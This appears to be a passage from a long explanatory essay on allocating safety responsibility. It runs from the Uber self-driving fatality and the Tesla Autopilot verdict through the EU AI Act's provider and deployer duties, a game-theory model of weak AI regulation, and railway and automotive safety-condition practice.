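The NTSB reviews decades of research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures. Researchers have found this problem, called automation complacency, in simulated industrial plants and in air traffic control, and it has contributed to aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also affects doctors who review AI drafts.

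If each operator in a fleet lost concentration for five seconds once per lap, 50,000 laps would contain 50,000 lapses. Nearly all would be harmless, so the operators would learn that looking away has no consequences. A company that relies on people never to lapse should expect lapses and needs another safeguard for when they happen.

But streaming a show for a whole trip is more than a lapse. The NTSB calls Vasquez's long look down a clear example of deliberate distraction, but elsewhere describes her inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency. The research explains a wandering mind better than a decision to start a video before setting off. The two may be connected, since idle people look for something to do. Other operators may have behaved similarly or much better, but Uber checked too few recordings to know.

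Uber (2020) told Congress how it had changed the safety driver's job. Each car again carried two people, and nobody sat behind the wheel for more than four hours a day or two hours at a stretch. A camera detected when the driver was distracted, sounded an alarm in the car and alerted a remote team. These changes made the task shorter and simpler and meant someone else could catch a lapse, so Uber no longer relied on the driver's willpower alone. The NTSB thought the changes began to address the problem.

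### The warning email

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an email to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software. The Information made the email public in December 2018.

Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology, and that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes his complaint that several backup drivers did not seem "properly vetted or trained". Miller added that Uber rarely fired drivers who repeatedly broke the rules.

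Miller also complained about how Uber handled reports of danger. A test car in Pittsburgh had swerved onto a pavement, and the incident was "essentially ignored" for days until he raised it with other managers, according to The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*. After a near-collision in November 2017, he wrote a report and pressed for an investigation, which took two weeks. Packt Hub says he was told such incidents "happen all of the time".

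Miller proposed cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately, MyJoyOnline reported. He also wanted more than one backup driver in each car and a rule letting junior employees halt testing. A second person in Vasquez's car might well have prevented the crash.

Accounts differ on how Uber responded. Futurism reported that the executives appeared to have ignored the email, while road.cc reported that Miller got no direct reply but learned the company would look into the situation. Miller left Uber three days after sending the email, two days before Herzberg died. Uber discussed his concerns in a safety review after the crash.

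Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with the NTSB's. Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February, but the NTSB's report lists 37 crashes and incidents over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car. The NTSB counted only cars that were driving themselves, so Miller may have included manual driving and minor scrapes. He wrote the email while still at Uber, but by the time it became public, he was working for a start-up that developed self-driving trucks.

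Uber could not have retrained its drivers or fixed its software in five days, but it could have grounded the cars or put a second person in some of them. However, its self-driving unit had no safety department, and the head of operations managed safety as an additional duty, without experience in safety management. Miller therefore had to send his warning to the people who ran the test programme, who would have had to slow their own work to act on it. After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department and a system for any employee to ask for testing to stop, much as Miller had suggested. Meyhofer later admitted to "missteps" in a statement to Business Insider.

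### Who answered for the crash

Uber stopped all its public-road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there a week later. Within two weeks of the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum. The settlement avoided a trial in which a jury might have divided the fault between Uber and its driver.

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney reviewing the case, concluded that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Her letter did not explain why. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that road safety advocates objected that the case left out Uber, her employer. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, one count of endangerment, and received three years' probation, according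 to Hawkins, in *Uber self driving crash fatal arizona update*.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

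Visual Expert, a website on human perception in accidents, argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. The criticism is partly fair, because the NTSB first explains that people are very poor at supervising automation and then names a failure to supervise as the probable cause. But the NTSB also had good evidence that an attentive driver could have stopped in time and that Vasquez had chosen not to watch. In a separate statement, NTSB vice-chairman Bruce Landsberg gave more weight to the company's role. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and suggested that Uber's managers had become complacent too, since they dropped the second operator when the tests seemed to be going well.

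### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have become what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a person in an automated system can serve a similar purpose when the system fails. The human operator nearest the failure takes the blame, despite having had only limited control over the system, while the technology and the company behind it escape much of the damage.

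The criminal case fits this description well. Managers, rather than Vasquez, decided to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, delay Uber's by a second, remove the second operator and leave the camera recordings unwatched. None of those managers was charged, and Vasquez was the only person convicted. Uber's design also made it likely that an operator would be blamed for a crash of this kind, because the software handed responsibility to the operator in an emergency without alerting them.

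Elish's idea fits other facts less well. It applies most clearly to operators who could have done little to prevent an accident, but Vasquez had a working brake and enough time to use it. She also chose to stream a show, which broke a rule she knew. Uber bore some of the consequences too. It paid a settlement, closed its Tempe operation, stopped public-road testing for nine months and received severe criticism from a federal agency.

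Elish's idea still applies when the operator is partly at fault. Vasquez may deserve blame for her own conduct while also taking some that belongs to the people who designed her job. The NTSB's investigation described both kinds of failure, but only hers led to a criminal conviction. A company that expects prosecutors to charge only the driver has less reason to pay for a second driver.

### A divided verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*

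A Florida jury did divide the fault in a similar case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and badly injuring her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

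The plaintiffs blamed Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and for doing too little to keep them attentive. Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to the law firm WSHB, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

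The jury set the compensation at $129 million. Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026) reports that Tesla's third came to about $43 million and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The jury punished Tesla even though it considered McGee twice as responsible. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately before the trial.

Unlike Uber with Vasquez, Tesla could not give McGee a co-driver or limit his hours, but it controlled where Autopilot would work and how closely the car checked that the driver was paying attention. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other carmakers to develop better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers. The verdict implies that a manufacturer may have to plan for a driver's inattention even if the driver is also at fault.

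The two cases followed different legal rules, so they don't show that juries are fairer than prosecutors. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a crime, and prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A civil jury can split responsibility by percentages under a lower standard of proof. If Herzberg's family had gone to trial, they might have won a similar verdict against Uber, or they might have received less than Uber paid them.

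Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, two business-friendly groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punishment, and that the jury itself held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would create a duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, manufacturers could more easily rely on a driver's attention without adding better ways to check it. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

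## How the EU AI Act divides duties along the supply chain

Prosecutors and a jury worked out who was responsible for the Uber and Tesla crashes only after people had died. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, assigns many duties in advance. Most of these duties apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, lending, education and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts.

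Suppose a furniture maker with 70 employees buys software that scores job applications. A software company built the tool on a large developer's language model. The Act treats the software company as the "provider" of a high-risk system, the model's developer as the provider of a general-purpose model, and the furniture maker as a deployer.

### What suppliers owe each other

Article 53 requires the model's developer to give documentation to companies that build on the model. The documentation has to explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

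In the example, the developer might warn in the documentation that the model reads some languages less reliably than others. The software company has to find out for itself whether the model ranks job applicants fairly, because the documentation probably would not cover that. Article 53 does not require the developer to test for every use a customer might choose.

Article 25 gives the software company some help. It requires any company that supplies a component, tool or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act does not set the terms of the agreement, so a small software company may still have to accept whatever a large developer offers. Brown warned of this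 problem with contracts in general.

Under Article 25, a customer such as the furniture maker can also become the provider by putting its own name on the hiring tool, substantially modifying it, or turning an AI system that was not high-risk into one that is. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which uses the text as amended in July 2026, still includes this rule.

The change of purpose is the easiest to make by accident. If the furniture maker's personnel manager cancels the hiring tool and asks a general chatbot to rank the applications instead, the company has probably turned the chatbot into a high-risk system. It would then take on the provider's duties of risk management, testing and technical documentation, which the software company used to handle. The chatbot's supplier would normally have to help, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it can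 do with a sentence in its usage policy.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The furniture maker must follow the tool's instructions, monitor its operation, and assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool to help make decisions about them. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

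That exception deals with one of the conflicts in the Anthropic case, where a demand for records clashed with privacy duties. Article 26 has no similar exception for a company that lacks staff. The deployer can organise its own resources under the article, so the furniture maker can choose who does the oversight and when, but somebody qualified has to do it.

Article 26 also sets out how deployers escalate problems outside the company, to the provider and to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules.

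| What the furniture maker notices | What Article 26 requires |
|---|---|
| Information relevant to the provider's own monitoring | Tell the provider |
| Reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use |
| A serious incident | Immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority |
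| Too few staff to follow the instructions | No specific duty to report |

If the personnel manager sees that the tool gives low scores to women who have taken maternity leave, the company has to stop using it and report the problem. The company needs only "reason to consider" that there may be a risk, not proof of discrimination. If there has been a serious incident and the company can't reach the software provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report the incident to the authority.

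This is a stronger route than Robbie Miller had at Uber, where he could only write to the people running the tests. But the duty falls on the company, not the employee who spots the danger, so the personnel manager still has to persuade the owner to switch off a tool he has paid for.

The last row of the table shows a gap in Article 26. The duty to suspend covers a tool that may be dangerous when people follow the instructions, but Article 26 provides no agreed way for a company to report that it can't follow them. Once the company is using the tool, reporting this voluntarily would mean admitting a breach, as it would for the pharmacy with the unstaffed queue.

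### The employer that cannot staff the oversight

Suppose the software company's instructions require a trained person to read each application before the employer acts on a recommended rejection. The tool recommends 900 rejections a month. Checking them takes 90 hours at six minutes each, but the personnel manager has 25 hours a month for this.

The furniture maker could pay someone for the other 65 hours, which is about two fifths of a full-time post. An outside recruiter could do the work if the company trained them on the tool and let them overrule it. But the company bought the tool to avoid reading 900 applications, and the tool saves little time if someone has to read them anyway.

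The company could use the tool less without anyone's permission. The manager can check 250 rejections in 25 hours, so the company might keep the tool for specialist jobs that attract few applicants and handle the rest without it.

The software company would have to agree to any redesign, such as having the tool mark the qualifications mentioned in each application instead of recommending rejections. The manager would then decide whom to interview, and would still have to read the applications, but perhaps faster. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and a provider whose typical customer can't staff the oversight has arguably failed to do this. But Article 26 doesn't oblige the software company to change its instructions because one customer finds them too demanding.

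Deployers who break Article 26 risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit for small companies is the lower of the two, so a furniture maker with a turnover of €8 million could be fined up to €240,000. A deployer may still be tempted to click "reject" 900 times without reading. The chance of an inspection is hard to estimate because these duties do not yet apply.

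Some deployers may not realise that they have any duties. In an article for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act reports repeatedly encountering the belief that compliance "is the vendor's job". The practitioner advises companies to be ready to show how they use, monitor and log each system, and how they escalate problems. For the furniture maker, a dated note of why it limited the tool to 250 rejections a month would be useful evidence.

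### The 2026 delay

The furniture maker now has more time to solve the problem. Its duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendment delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The amendment left in place the duties that already applied, including the Article 53 duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025.

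The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into methods a company can follow. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the duties once standards and other support were available, with final dates in case they were late. The adopted law has fixed dates instead. BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* adds that the EU had too few bodies that certify products.

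This is a fair argument for the software company, which would have had to certify its tool without an agreed way to test it. The delay works like a public waiver for a whole market, with an end date, but it did not require anyone to assess the risk of any particular system.

The argument is weaker for deployers. The furniture maker doesn't need a European standard to put a competent person in charge of its hiring tool, or to stop using the tool when it seems to discriminate. The EU could have postponed only the duties that depended on standards, though deployers would then have had to follow instructions that providers were not yet required to write properly.

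BISI describes the delay as a retreat from the EU's "regulation-first" approach. The delay leaves people who apply for jobs in 2027 without the protection of the Act's rules on oversight and suspension, though discrimination and data protection law still cover them. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have already spent money that slower competitors could put off spending. The delay also has a lasting effect. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their makers later change the design significantly, so a later start date exempts more systems.

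### A model of who pays for safety

Because of the delay, the developer of a general-purpose model already has duties, while most companies building high-risk products on it do not yet have to meet theirs. The computer scientists Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari studied how safety depends on where such duties fall. Their central finding is that a weak safety rule aimed only at the downstream company can make the final product less safe than no rule at all. Their paper appeared in PNAS on 20 July 2026, and an earlier version, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), sets out the mathematics.

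The model has two players. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and an integrator adapts it for a particular market and sells the product. Each can spend money on performance, written α (alpha), and on safety, written β (beta). They move in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, for the integrator, or for both.
2. The developer brings the model to performance α₀ and safety β₀, or gives up.
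3. The integrator raises these to α₁ and β₁, or gives up.
4. The product earns revenue. The developer receives a share δ (delta), and the integrator receives the rest.

Better performance and better safety both increase revenue. Each company pays only for its own improvements, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost. Each company tries to maximize its profit, which is its share of the revenue minus its costs.

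An early version of the paper leaves performance out to show how the incentives for safety work. In that version, Laufer and colleagues write the two profits as:

Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Integrator's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. In the case below, all three are 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, so δ is 0.5.

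### Why a weak minimum can backfire

Without a rule, the integrator adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns. With these numbers, it adds 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer knows this and also adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.188.

Suppose a regulator requires the integrator to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.40, which the product already exceeds. The developer can now spend nothing on safety. If it does, the integrator has to supply the whole 0.40 itself. The integrator's costs rise to 0.16, but its half of the revenue is 0.20, so staying in business is still slightly better than giving up. The developer also receives 0.20 and has no costs, so it makes more than the 0.188 it made before. The requirement therefore lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.40.

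The developer could not do this without the rule. Without it, if the developer spent nothing, the integrator would add only its usual 0.25, and the developer's share of the revenue would be just 0.125. The rule guarantees that someone else will do the missing work. Laufer called this "free-riding" in an interview quoted in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026).

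The table applies the same formulas to other rules.

| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the final product | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.40 | None beyond the developer's | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
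| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.40 lowers safety if it applies to the integrator and raises it if it applies to the developer. In this case, only minimums between 0.375 and 0.50 lower safety. With a minimum below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before, and a minimum above 0.50 forces the product to be safer than it was without a rule.

A strict rule for the integrator alone can therefore produce a safe product. If the integrator's minimum is 1.00, the final safety level is the same whether or not the developer has a minimum too. But if the developer has no minimum, it does just enough to stop the integrator from giving up, and takes all the profit. The integrator only breaks even, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of the market.

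### Why rules for both can raise profits

With minimum safety levels of 0.50 and 1.00, both companies earn 0.250, compared with 0.188 without any rule. This seems odd, since the companies could have chosen these levels without a rule.

The developer and the integrator could have raised safety voluntarily, but neither could trust the other to do so. Suppose the developer raises its safety level to 0.50 and the integrator promises to bring the product to 1.00. Once the developer has spent its money, the integrator does better by breaking the promise. If it adds only its usual 0.25, it earns 0.313 instead of 0.250, and the developer is left with 0.125. The developer foresees this and doesn't invest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best choice for itself leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. A legal minimum lets the developer rely on the integrator's promise.

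Suppose a regulator sets the developer's minimum slightly above what the developer would have done anyway, by an amount ε (epsilon), and makes the integrator add ε as well. The product becomes safer by 2ε. The extra profit arises because each company receives its share of the revenue from 2ε but pays for only ε. The developer's profit changes by δrε − c₀ε², which is positive as long as ε is small. In the example, ε is 0.25 and the developer gains 0.0625.

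The developer and the integrator might not need a regulator if their contract let each promise a measurable safety level and sue the other over a breach. Laufer and colleagues assume that the two companies can agree only on how to split revenue, but acknowledge that other contracts could give different results. Article 25 requires agreements covering information, access and assistance. These could include a promised safety level, but the Act doesn't require one, and the companies would have to agree on how to measure it.

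### How far the result extends

In the full model, which includes both performance and safety, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak downstream rule backfires whenever both companies would invest in both qualities without regulation. The proof holds whether safety work makes performance cheaper or, up to a limit, more expensive. They also prove that small minimums for both companies raise both companies' profits in many of the same cases. This second proof does not cover cases where safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, because the market may already reward enough investment in both.

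They also checked whether the companies could avoid the problem by renegotiating their shares after hearing the rule. In 49,686 simulated games, they compared three ways of reaching a deal, including one that maximised total profit and one that favoured the company with less. Some weak rules still backfired under all three.

These results describe an imaginary market. Laufer wrote in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not measure any existing law or establish whether governments should use audits, liability or taxes. It shows that a rule can backfire, but not how often a real rule would fall in the range that causes this. Regulators also do not know in advance that the market would reach exactly 0.50.

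The model assumes that the regulator can measure safety as a single number and that penalties are strict enough to prevent cheating. But in the earlier cases of Kumma's makers and the doctors who approved faulty drafts, it was hard to observe whether they met their requirements. If an integrator can fake compliance, a developer that relies on it may leave a product even less safe than the minimum.

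The model also assumes that customers pay more for safer products. This is plausible when a hospital buys software, but less so when the harm falls on people other than the customer. An employer may not pay extra for a tool that treats rejected applicants more fairly. If customers pay nothing extra for safety, neither company invests in it without a rule, so a weak rule cannot reduce their investment.

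The AI Act also differs from the rule that backfires because it places duties on model developers as well as downstream companies. But Article 53's documentation duty does not set a minimum level of safety, so a developer could accurately describe a poorly protected model and leave the software company to fix it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. This is closer to the upstream minimum in the theoretical model, though it mostly covers risks like large-scale cyberattacks, not unfair hiring.

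### When a company can't meet the minimum

In the model, a company that would lose money by complying gives up, so there is no product and both companies earn nothing. The model does not include waivers, requests for more time or secret breaches.

The threat of giving up has a useful effect. Suppose safety work costs the integrator four times as much as in the first example, perhaps because it is a small company with no specialists. If the developer spends nothing, the integrator can't reach a minimum of 0.40 without a loss, so it leaves. The early version of the paper gives the developer's safety level needed to keep it in the market:

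β₀ ≥ θ − √((1 − δ)rθ / c₁)

Here θ (theta) is the integrator's minimum. With these numbers, the developer must reach about 0.18, and it does so because earning something is better than earning nothing. The integrator supplies the rest and breaks even. In effect, the developer has taken over the part of the requirement that the integrator could not meet.

Real developers have less reason to be helpful than the developer in this example, which has only one customer. Losing FoloToy would barely affect OpenAI's revenue, so the toymaker would have had little influence if it had threatened to give up. A developer might respond if hundreds of small companies had the same difficulty, but each of them would have to report it, whereas the model assumes that the developer already knows everyone's costs.

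The model probably applies to the furniture maker's problem in a similar way. If many small employers stopped buying the hiring tool because they couldn't staff the oversight, the software company would have a good reason to redesign it. If they bought the tool and ignored the instructions, the company would keep its revenue and might never learn that they couldn't meet the requirement.

### Companies that modify models

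Laufer and colleagues assume that an integrator can only add to the safety it receives, though they acknowledge in a footnote that adapting a model can also damage its safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) is mainly concerned with this risk. It considers companies and individuals who modify somebody else's model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data) or by adding software that extends its abilities. Its proposals would cover the software company if it had fine-tuned the model on past hiring decisions, but not the furniture maker, which uses its tool unchanged.

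Modifying a model can increase risk unintentionally. For example, training a model to find faults in a company's own software may also make it better at attacking other people's. Others may remove safeguards on purpose. Williams and colleagues point out that such changes can undermine rules that apply only to the original developer, who can't predict every modification. But the company making the change may not know enough about the original model to judge the effects.

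They compare three options for governments.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the companies that modify models | A regulator can act directly against whoever raised the risk | There are very many of them, and small ones may struggle to comply |
| Make the original developers limit the risk from modifications | Developers are few and usually have money and expertise | Developers may forbid useful changes, and some risky ones will get past them |
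| Issue voluntary guidance or clarify liability law | It adds few burdens | It may do too little about serious risks |

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now for both original developers and the companies that modify their models. When governments regulate the original developers, the paper recommends including some duties to limit the risks from modification. It also recommends that governments monitor the companies that modify models and be ready to impose targeted duties on those that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. These duties could include testing a modified model for dangerous new abilities and reporting incidents.

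Starting with the original developers makes sense where they keep control of the model. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own service can screen the training data and test the resulting model before release. It can set up these checks once for thousands of customers, many of whom, like the small toymakers, lack the staff to do the testing themselves. Laufer's model also supports placing a duty on the original developer, since a weak duty on the modifying company alone could encourage the developer to do less.

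The case for direct duties is stronger for open-weight models, because developers can't control them after release. Voluntary guidance will help a careful company but won't stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards. Liability law may deter a business with money to lose, but it usually applies after the harm has happened, and only if the victim can identify who modified the model.

Direct duties would still need a sensible threshold. A rule for everyone who fine-tunes a model would cover the hiring-software company, a student doing a project and a criminal building a hacking tool. Williams and colleagues would focus the duties on modifications likely to create unacceptable risk, which would exempt most small companies. But a company may need to test its modified model to learn whether it is above the threshold, and a small company may be unable to do that without the original developer's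 help.

The AI Act leaves part of this question open. It recognises that modifying a general-purpose model can create a new model, and the company that modified it could then have a model developer's duties. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected this to apply to very few companies. The hiring-software company would probably not be among them, but it will have a provider's duties for the tool itself from December 2027.

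## How car and railway engineers hand over safety conditions

The AI Act gives a deployer no set way to report that it can't follow a supplier's instructions. Car and railway engineers have procedures for this problem, because they often buy parts from suppliers who don't know where the parts will be used. A chip maker may sell the same chip for brakes and for steering, and a signalling company may sell the same equipment to railways in several countries.

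### Assumptions of use in cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls a part designed without a specific vehicle in mind a "safety element out of context". The supplier imagines a vehicle, works out the safety requirements the part would have to meet in it, and builds the part to meet them. The supplier then lists its assumptions about the vehicle, known as assumptions of use, in a safety manual.

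The integrator is usually a carmaker or a company that builds a larger system for one. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German electronics industry association, says that before using the part, the integrator must check that the supplier designed it for the vehicle's actual safety requirements and that the vehicle meets the assumptions of use. An integrator that departs from the safety manual must justify doing so. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, is stricter and tells the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption.

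The supplier can test the part alone but not in a finished car, so it leaves that test to the carmaker. If the carmaker violates one of the supplier's assumptions, the part may still work perfectly, but the supplier's safety argument no longer holds, as Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains.

ZVEI's guideline includes a worked example about steering-lock software, which should lock the steering wheel only when the car is stationary. If a faulty message reports a speed of zero while the car is travelling at 100 km/h, the software could lock the wheel. The engineers add a check on each message, but they also need the rest of the car to supply a speed signal that meets the standard's strictest safety level.

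Suppose a supplier sells this software to a carmaker whose speed signal meets only a lower level. Embitel, an automotive engineering company, says that a mismatch triggers a formal change process, which starts with an analysis of its effects. If the mismatch matters for safety, somebody has to change the software or the vehicle, or reject the software.

The supplier could change the software so that it also reads the wheel sensors and locks the steering only if both sources agree. Anthropic made this kind of change when it redesigned its data retention rule as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

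The carmaker could instead improve the speed signal or add a separate device that blocks the lock while the car is moving. ZVEI's guideline allows such extra safety measures. If neither company can make a change at a reasonable cost, the part is unsuitable and the carmaker has to buy a different one.

In Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, one industry representative says that suppliers and customers now negotiate over who should handle what, and that they often "tripped up" in the past because they hadn't discussed it. Another estimates that the safety process adds 30 to 40% to the overall effort. That is a supplier's own estimate, but it suggests why a company selling cheap access to a language model might not want to go through this process with every customer.

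The method is also difficult to use when a part has several possible uses. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a flat electric motor that one of them advised on. A carmaker could fit a motor to each wheel, combine one on the rear axle with one at each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. A motor that suddenly stopped could affect the car differently in each layout, so the supplier had to consider them all, which was harder than analysing one real car.

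### Application conditions on the railways

Railway engineers record similar assumptions as "safety-related application conditions". EN 50129 (NEN, 2018), a European standard for electronic signalling equipment, sets out the rules. When a supplier develops a product for general use, the supplier's assumptions about the product's surroundings become conditions for whoever installs it, unless the railway's own procedures already cover them. The conditions can concern configuration, maintenance, staff instructions or which software versions work together.

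A company that builds on another company's equipment must show, for each of that equipment's safety conditions, either that its own system fulfils the condition or that it has passed the condition on to the next company. Suppose a radio manufacturer requires a restart every 30 days. A signalling company can fulfil the condition by making its system restart the radio automatically, or it can pass the condition on to the railway, which must then assign the job to its operating or maintenance staff.

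AI supply chains have no general equivalent. Jewitt and colleagues found that restrictive licence terms often disappear between a model and an application. If a software company had to account for every condition, as a signalling company does, it could still ignore one, but its safety documents would show a visible gap.

A new edition is replacing the 2018 one. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) says the older British version will remain available until it is withdrawn in May 2029. The new edition still has sections on how one product's safety case depends on another's.

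In *Safety-Related Application Conditions*, Bitsch, Feucht and Gough (2009) warn that a large number of application conditions can be very difficult to manage, and that some are very laborious to fulfil or so restrictive for the user that they obstruct the product's introduction. Ambiguous wording can be dangerous, because the people who receive a condition may never take the measure its writer intended.

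Unfulfilled conditions can accumulate as each company passes them to the next. If a signalling system contains 20 products with 15 conditions each, and its builder fulfils two thirds of the 300 conditions, the railway still receives 100. Writing a condition also costs a supplier less than redesigning a product, so a supplier under pressure may pass on a risk it could have removed.

### The signallers' check on the Cambrian Coast line

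On 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without the temporary speed limits that the signalling system should have sent them. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, but no accident resulted, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

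The day before, the line's control computer had restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. A restart erased the temporary limits from its memory, so a second computer had to send them again. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had built this second computer to a lower safety level than the line required, and used human review to make up the difference. After each restart, signallers had to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list before they let trains run again.

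RAIB's *Report 17/2019 Cambrian Coast line* (2019) explains why this check failed. The same software reloaded the limits and updated the signallers' screen. When it stopped working, probably because of a corrupted database, it sent no limits to the control computer. The screen still showed the old limits in green as active, so a signaller could follow the instructions exactly and see nothing wrong.

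The check therefore also depended on the screen receiving its data by a separate route. Nobody had written this condition down, and RAIB thinks the programmers in Spain probably didn't know about it.

Engineers had adapted the same equipment for a French high-speed line, where maintenance staff elsewhere set the temporary limits. After every restart, the signallers would have had to ask these staff to check the limits and unlock the system. The engineers therefore changed the control computer's memory to keep the limits through a restart, so the French line needed no human check. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales, even after the line had opened, but it thought the signallers' check made this unnecessary.

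The French railway got the safer design because the human check would have been awkward there. In Wales the check looked easy, so the weaker design stayed. A deployer's complaint about a requirement may therefore lead to an improvement that would also help deployers who never complained.

Two other organisations might have caught the problem. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, asked for evidence that somebody had fully assessed the second computer, and gave the issue its most serious rating. It dropped the issue after seeing a French review written before the French engineers changed the memory. Network Rail, which owns the line, also accepted the safety documents, and RAIB concluded that the company probably lacked the experience to examine them rigorously. After the incident, staff began verifying the limits with a separate data logger instead of relying on the screen alone.

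### Why warnings rank below safer design

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, ranks the ways a manufacturer can reduce a risk. The manufacturer should first look for a design that is safe in itself, then for protective measures such as guards and alarms. Warnings, instructions and training come last.

Suppose a syringe pump could deliver a drug too fast. The manufacturer could fit a motor that can't exceed a safe rate, add an alarm that stops the pump, or tell nurses in the manual to check the rate twice. The instruction works only if every nurse reads it, remembers it and has time to follow it. The rate-limited motor works just as well on a busy night shift with a new nurse, and the manufacturer can test it before selling the pump.

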